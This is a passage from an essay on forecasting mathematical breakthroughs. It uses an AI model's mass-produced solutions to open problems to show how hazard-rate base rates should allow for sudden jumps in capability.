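Much of the increase came from the number of attempts. In October, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released 372 results on a single day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classes 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as special cases. The model therefore produced a result for about 9% of the problems and a full solution for about 6%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT's Pro tier, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to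 $1,000. Davidson's formula, which multiplies the rate per unit of effort by the effort per year to get the yearly hazard rate, describes the increase well because both factors rose at once.

The 372 results also provide much less evidence about arrival dates than 372 separate events would, because they followed from a single event, the development of a model that could solve such problems.

### Base rates after a jump

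Applying Bergal's rate to the Riemann hypothesis in 2020 would have given about a 4% chance of a proof within seven years. That calculation was right on the unstated assumption that only people would do mathematics during those years.

A forecaster can allow for a jump without knowing when it will come. Suppose the hazard rate for a proof starts at 0.006 a year, and each year has about a 5% chance of bringing an AI that raises it to 0.77. The chance of a proof within seven years is then 28%. The forecaster's hazard rate climbs smoothly from 0.006 to about 0.05 within three years because it averages over the possible dates of the jump, while the actual rate stays flat until the jump happens. A smooth curve can be a sensible forecast even when the change itself would be abrupt, provided the forecaster replaces the curve as soon as the jump becomes visible.

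Centuries of mathematical history help in estimating the old base rate but not the chance of a jump, which matters far more in this example. Doubling the base rate to 0.012 a year raises the seven-year probability from 28% to about 31%, while doubling the chance of a jump raises it to about 46%.

The new rate may not last either. OpenAI's model made no progress on roughly nine in ten of the problems it tried, and those are presumably harder on average than the ones it solved. With the same model and the same effort, the rate should fall as the easier problems are solved. A better model could raise it again, so a forecaster who assumes a constant 0.77 a year would repeat the mistake of the one who relied on 0.006.
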